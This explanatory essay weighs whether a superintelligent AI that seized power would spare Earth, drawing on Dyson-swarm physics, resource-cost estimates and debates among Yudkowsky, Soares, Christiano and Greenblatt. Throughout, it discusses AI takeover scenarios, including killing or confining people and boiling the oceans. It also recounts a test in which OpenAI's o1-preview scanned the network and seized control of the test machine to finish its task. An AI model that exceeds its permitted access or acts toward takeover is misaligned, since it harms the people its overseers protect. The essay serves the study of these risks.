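Suppose data centres grew a thousandfold before much of their hardware moved to space. By Binder's figures, powering them would take an area of solar panels the size of Libya, containing roughly 60 million tonnes of copper, more than the world mines in two years. Cooling all the computers by evaporation would use about 600 cubic kilometres of water a year, some 15% of the fresh water people now take from rivers, lakes and wells. The owners could avoid most of that water use, at some expense, by cooling with seawater or sealed loops.

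People could lose land in this way without anyone breaking the law. A hectare of panels that averages 40 watts per square metre produces 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $105,000 at three cents each. A hectare of good wheat yields perhaps eight tonnes, worth about $1,600. Even if the panels and their upkeep cost nine tenths of the income from power, the solar company would keep $10,500, more than six times what the wheat sells for. This hardly affects food prices today, because demand for power is limited and panels can go in deserts, but an AI that always wanted more power would remove the limit on demand.

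*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that economics can't guarantee that people will have work, because AIs may compete with them for energy, living space and whatever it takes to produce food. The essay adds that societies could tax AIs' owners or limit how much of these resources AIs use, and that societies don't generally let everyone starve. These political remedies work only while people can enforce them.

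An AI that ignored property rights could take much more, and living things would be most useful to it as fuel at the start. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, which is about right for land. All the living matter on Earth holds roughly 2 × 10²² joules, or 33 years of human energy use. A complete Dyson swarm would collect that much energy from the Sun in about 50 millionths of a second.

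The oceans could also be useful early on. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) points out that an AI would start on Earth, where it could boil away the oceans to cool its computers. Even without boiling them, it could use them as coolant by warming them from their average of about 4 °C to 60 °C. This would absorb 3.2 × 10²⁶ joules, enough to cool machines for about ten years if they used energy at 50,000 times the rate people do now. Hardly anything in the sea would survive, and probably little on land would either.

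Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares under the same post. He thinks that damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is both more important and more plausible than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun. The timing supports his view, because waste heat would warm Earth by a degree in less than seven years if energy use doubled every year, while taking Mercury apart to build a swarm would take decades.

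### The billionaire and the $77

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes an argument often made by people who are less worried about AI, that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the Solar System is so large. Earth catches one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for Earth in its swarm of solar collectors would give up that share of the light. The same share of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't, because being able to spare something isn't a reason to give it up, and Yudkowsky argues that the same holds for an AI and Earth's sunlight.

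Arnault gives to charity and would surely pay $77 to save a planet, but this is consistent with Yudkowsky's comparison, which covers only spending on a goal that the spender doesn't have. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. So the size of the Solar System isn't enough to protect Earth unless something in the AI's goals makes Earth worth the resources it would give up by sparing it.

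Trading with the machines might not secure people's access to sunlight. Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even a side that is better at everything. But the law only compares trading with not trading, not with taking the other side's land. Suppose a plot of land feeds someone whose work is worth one unit a day to the machines, while solar panels on the same plot would power computers that produce 50. The machines would gain more by taking the plot than by trading with the person.

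*On comparative advantage and AGI* reaches a similar conclusion about wages. It explains that the law of comparative advantage shows how to divide tasks to produce the most, but not how much anyone earns, so a wage could be too low to live on. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic, arguing that people differ enough from AIs to specialise and trade with them, and that people control the wealth that automation will create. The second reason matters more, because people with wealth could live well even if their work were worth little. But it assumes that they keep control of that wealth, which Yudkowsky doubts.

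Yudkowsky also cites the European settlement of the Americas, where peaceful trade was not necessarily more profitable than taking the land. *Comparative advantage and AI* makes a similar comparison, and one reader objected that settlers and Native Americans traded intensively. They exchanged furs and deerskins, and shell beads called wampum were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The reply was that settlers stole far more than they traded. Both points are fair, and together they support Yudkowsky's argument, since even heavy trade didn't stop settlers from taking most of the land.

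He still has to explain why any AI would want all the sunlight, since a system with a task it can finish might stop at a few gigawatts. His simplest answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program and read a secret text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found that it could control the computer running the test, and launched a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

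The test shows that training on hard problems can make an AI persistent, but it gives little evidence about whether an AI would be greedy for resources, because the model needed only that one text. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. The commercial argument is stronger because it doesn't require most AIs to be greedy. One system with an open-ended goal could take all the sunlight if neither people nor other AIs stopped it.

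### How large the gap would have to be

The $77 is a minimum, and the real price depends on where the collectors are. Suppose a complete swarm surrounds the Sun at Mercury's distance but must let Earth's usual sunlight through. If the Sun were a point, a permanently empty band in the plane of Earth's orbit would need to take up only 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area, and a hole that followed Earth would take up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

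But the Sun is much wider than Earth, and light from its whole disc has to get through. From Mercury, the Sun appears 1°22′40″ across, according to Nave, in *Mercury Data*, so its radius is 0.0120 of Mercury's distance from it. The beam of light that reaches Earth narrows on the way. By the time it passes Mercury's orbit, 0.387 of the way to Earth, its radius as a share of Mercury's distance is

0.0120 × (1 − 0.387) + 0.00004 ≈ 0.0074

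where the last small term allows for the width of Earth itself. A band that reaches this far on either side of the plane takes up 0.74% of the swarm. A round hole takes up

0.0074² / 4 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

which is 30,000 times Earth's share of the light. The hole would be about 860,000 km wide, more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon.

Nearly all the light that escapes through the hole misses Earth, so other collectors farther out could catch it. If they caught all of it, the AI would lose only the one part in 2.2 billion that reaches Earth, but it would need an extra layer of equipment.

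The permanently empty band is harder to arrange than it sounds. Every ordinary orbit around the Sun has the Sun's centre in its plane, so it crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each trip. To keep the band empty, the AI would have to use sunlight to hold its collectors up. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, gives the mass per square metre at which the pressure of sunlight on a perfect mirror balances the Sun's gravity:

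σ* = L / (2πGMc)

Here L is the Sun's power output, M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The result is about 1.5 grams per square metre, a fiftieth of the weight of office paper. The collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's main plan would weigh about 2,600 times as much for the same area. McInnes shows that a swarm of hovering mirrors is generally unstable but can in principle stabilise itself if it forms a dense cloud.

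A hole that follows Earth would sacrifice much less power, and the collectors could stay in ordinary orbits. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is physically possible but point out that collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to move faster than Earth. They would therefore keep passing through the hole. Each one could turn edge-on to the Sun while it crossed, which would take at most about seven hours. Averaged over the whole swarm, each collector would lose about seven minutes of power a year.

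The collectors would need steering anyway. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) notes that swarms need active station-keeping and debris control, because collisions could set off a chain reaction. An AI able to prevent that could also keep the collectors from blocking Earth's sunlight, as long as it continued to choose to.

### Heat from the collectors

Letting sunlight through a hole in the swarm wouldn't be enough to protect Earth, because the swarm would also give off nearly all the energy it collects as infrared light. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power from this infrared as it does from sunlight today, an average of 340 watts per square metre, in addition to the sunlight. By the simple formula for waste heat, Earth would warm by about 70 K if it absorbed all of the infrared. That figure is very rough, because the air would absorb much of the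 infrared high up, but it is far more warming than climate models predict would boil away the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the heat would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

If the swarm left no hole for sunlight, Earth could warm instead of freezing. Infrared from the swarm could replace the lost sunlight watt for watt, and Earth would absorb more of it, because Earth reflects 30% of sunlight but very little infrared. The simple formula gives 27 K of warming. Soares says Earth would freeze, and *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* also expects a swarm to reduce the energy that reaches Earth's surface. But Earth would freeze only if the swarm sent its heat in other directions, or used its power for something that carried the energy away, such as launching probes to other stars. Earth would be dark in either case, and plants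 can't grow on infrared light.

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that life on Earth could persist alongside a swarm of solar panels only if the swarm extended beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, a complete swarm would warm the planet by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. His compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would produce 4% of the Sun's power as electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K, but it would require 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

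If that were the only way to keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to give up most of the Sun's power, far more than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. But the AI could instead put a mirror between Earth and the swarm. Seen from Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance extends 23° from the Sun on every side. To hide it, a reflecting screen 1.5 million km from Earth would need a radius of about 640,000 km, with a small hole in the middle for sunlight. Its area would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's. If the screen absorbed 2% of the infrared and emitted half of that towards Earth, the planet would warm by about one degree. Holding such a wide screen in position would take constant effort, but the AI could still deal with the heat using a small fraction of the resources needed for the swarm.

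### Earth as raw material

An AI might also want Earth itself as raw material. Earth has half the total mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that had used up the other three could double its supply of metal and rock by taking Earth apart. Earth has only about three millionths of the Solar System's mass, but nearly all the rest is in the Sun. The Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and lifting material out of it would be an enormous undertaking, so the rocky planets are much easier sources of metal and rock.

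An AI dismantling the rocky planets would have a reason to leave Earth until last, because Earth has the strongest gravity of the four. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes 63 million joules, compared with 54 million for Venus, 13 million for Mars and 9 million for Mercury. Earth's gravity would delay an AI with a complete Dyson swarm but not stop it. Lifting all of Earth's material into space would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. With the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, this would take about seven months.

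Whether an AI would want that much matter depends on what it would use it for. A swarm of very thin solar collectors needs only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, so an AI that wanted only sunlight could leave Earth's matter where it is. An AI that wanted as much computer memory as possible would eventually have a use for all of it.

### The cost of waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that sparing Earth would cost the AI time, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies beyond its reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay takes about one light year off that distance. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost per year is

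3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion.

The length of the delay depends on how fast the AI could grow. Suppose it stopped adding industry on Earth when waste heat had warmed the planet by a degree. If it had continued until the oceans boiled, it could have doubled its industry three or four more times and sent correspondingly more machinery into space. Stopping early therefore delays it by at most three or four doubling times, which is three or four years if its industry doubles every year, or three or four months if it doubles every month.

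Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post that estimates how many people would die if AIs seized power. He thinks the delay would be the main downside of sparing people, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The calculation above supports his estimate, since even a four-year delay would lose only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of those resources.

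The table converts these costs into shares of Arnault's fortune.

| What the AI gives up | Share | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A year's head start | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe | $31 |
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $77 |
| Earth's matter, if it can use the Sun's | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Solar System | $510,000 |
| A hole that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm | $2.3 million |
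| A screen against the swarm's heat | 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area | $5 million |
| A permanently empty band | 0.74% of the swarm | $1.3 billion |
| Earth's matter, if it can use only rocky planets | 51% of their mass | $86 billion |

These losses assume that the AI spares the whole planet. It would give up far less by sparing only the people. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Greenblatt warns that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which could take even fewer resources.

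An AI that controls the Sun would lose little by sparing Earth, apart from the resources needed to replace Earth's matter, and writers on both sides agree on this. Their physical disagreements are mostly about speed. Christiano thinks that the fast growth Yudkowsky and Soares expect would imply a delay of hours or days, so the AI would lose even less by sparing Earth. Their main disagreement is about whether the AI would value people at all.

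### Whether a little concern would be enough

Christiano argues that when an AI would give up so little by leaving Earth alone, even a very slight preference about people, for or against, will outweigh what it gains by using Earth. A trillionth of the world's economy is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks minds usually have messy preferences, so it would be odd to be certain that an AI would have no such concern for the civilisation that built it.

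Greenblatt thinks that if AIs seize power against their developers' wishes, there is an 85% chance they will have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive won't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and suffices. After allowing for stronger motives and other causes of death, he estimates that such a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. A reader who accepted his reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. These estimates are guesses, and they differ almost entirely because Greenblatt and the reader disagree about what training does to an AI's goals.

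A slight motive to leave Earth alone might not be enough if the AI is impatient. If it values next year's output at 90% of this year's, a one-month delay would make it lose almost 1% of everything it hopes to get, hundreds of millions of times the loss from galaxies it could no longer reach after waiting a month. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal from people.

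Rivalry between AIs is a bigger obstacle to leaving Earth alone. Suppose two AIs of equal size double their industry every month, and one of them pauses for a month to protect Earth. Its share of their combined industry falls from half to a third. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover, because a few days' lead could win one AI a much larger share. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, since he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, an AI that cared slightly about people would give up less by protecting them, though he doubts it would care at all.

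Soares also thinks an AI would see people as a threat, because a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another. He expects killing everyone to be easier than watching them all. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that an AI would have the resources for several superintelligent guards per person. At ten kilowatts of computing per person, guarding eight billion people would take a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. But that is four times as much energy as people now use for everything, so it would strain the energy supply of an AI that had not yet expanded beyond Earth. The threat is most likely to matter early, when the AI is weakest and people could still build a serious rival.

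### Caring about the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares answer Christiano's argument directly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (*If Anyone Builds It*). They argue that an AI has to care about people in the right way, and that there are many wrong ways. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. Another might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. A third might count all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

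They offer these examples as illustrations, not forecasts. The examples are a good reason not to expect a pleasant future from an AI that cares only slightly about people, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people survive in several of them. Soares grants that people might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like people, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival. The dispute is therefore partly about which outcomes count as death.

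An AI might also value Earth as people value a nature reserve. People protect about a sixth of the world's land, and an AI that spared Earth would be setting aside only 0.2% of the mass of the planets. But people have tended to protect mountains, deserts and other land that few wanted to farm. Yudkowsky and Soares add that conservationists would change nature if they could, for example by removing mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that liked having people around might similarly alter them to suit its taste. This is speculation about an unknown mind, but it shows a gap in the nature reserve argument, because wanting to keep a species is different from wanting its members to live as they choose.

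An AI that valued Earth as it is could go beyond leaving it alone and keep it habitable for longer. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will eventually make the planet too hot for life. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) simulates a Dyson swarm that focuses sunlight on a small part of the Sun's surface to drive off material, because a lighter Sun burns its fuel more slowly. In the simulation, Earth stays in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that an AI might lift matter from the Sun to fuel its own power plants, which could be done with similar machinery.

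### Caution towards other powers

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because it was unsure who else was watching. Christiano suggests that a civilisation which kept control of its own AIs could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes that it has defeated its makers. The civilisation would then reward the AIs that behaved kindly. A real AI that had just seized power couldn't be sure it was outside such a simulation. Suppose sparing Earth costs it a billionth of its resources, and it expects a reward of a thousandth if it is in a test. It should spare Earth if it puts the chance of a test above

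10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million.

The AI might also expect to meet aliens, who could reward it for keeping people alive or refuse to trust it if it had killed its makers. Greenblatt includes deals with agents the AI can never contact, in which each side acts on its prediction of what the other will do. He thinks it would be enough if a small fraction of such agents cared about people.

Soares doesn't rule out that an AI would save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. He says this isn't what people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone, and he finds the more abstract arguments about distant agents confused. The reasoning also depends on what the hidden judges want. If some would reward the AI for sparing Earth and others for using it as efficiently as possible, the AI would have to estimate how common each kind is and how large its rewards would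 be. Christiano and Greenblatt can reasonably reply that civilisations which evolved as ours did are more likely to reward kindness than its opposite. The AI would still have to find that reply convincing and care about rewards that might never arrive.
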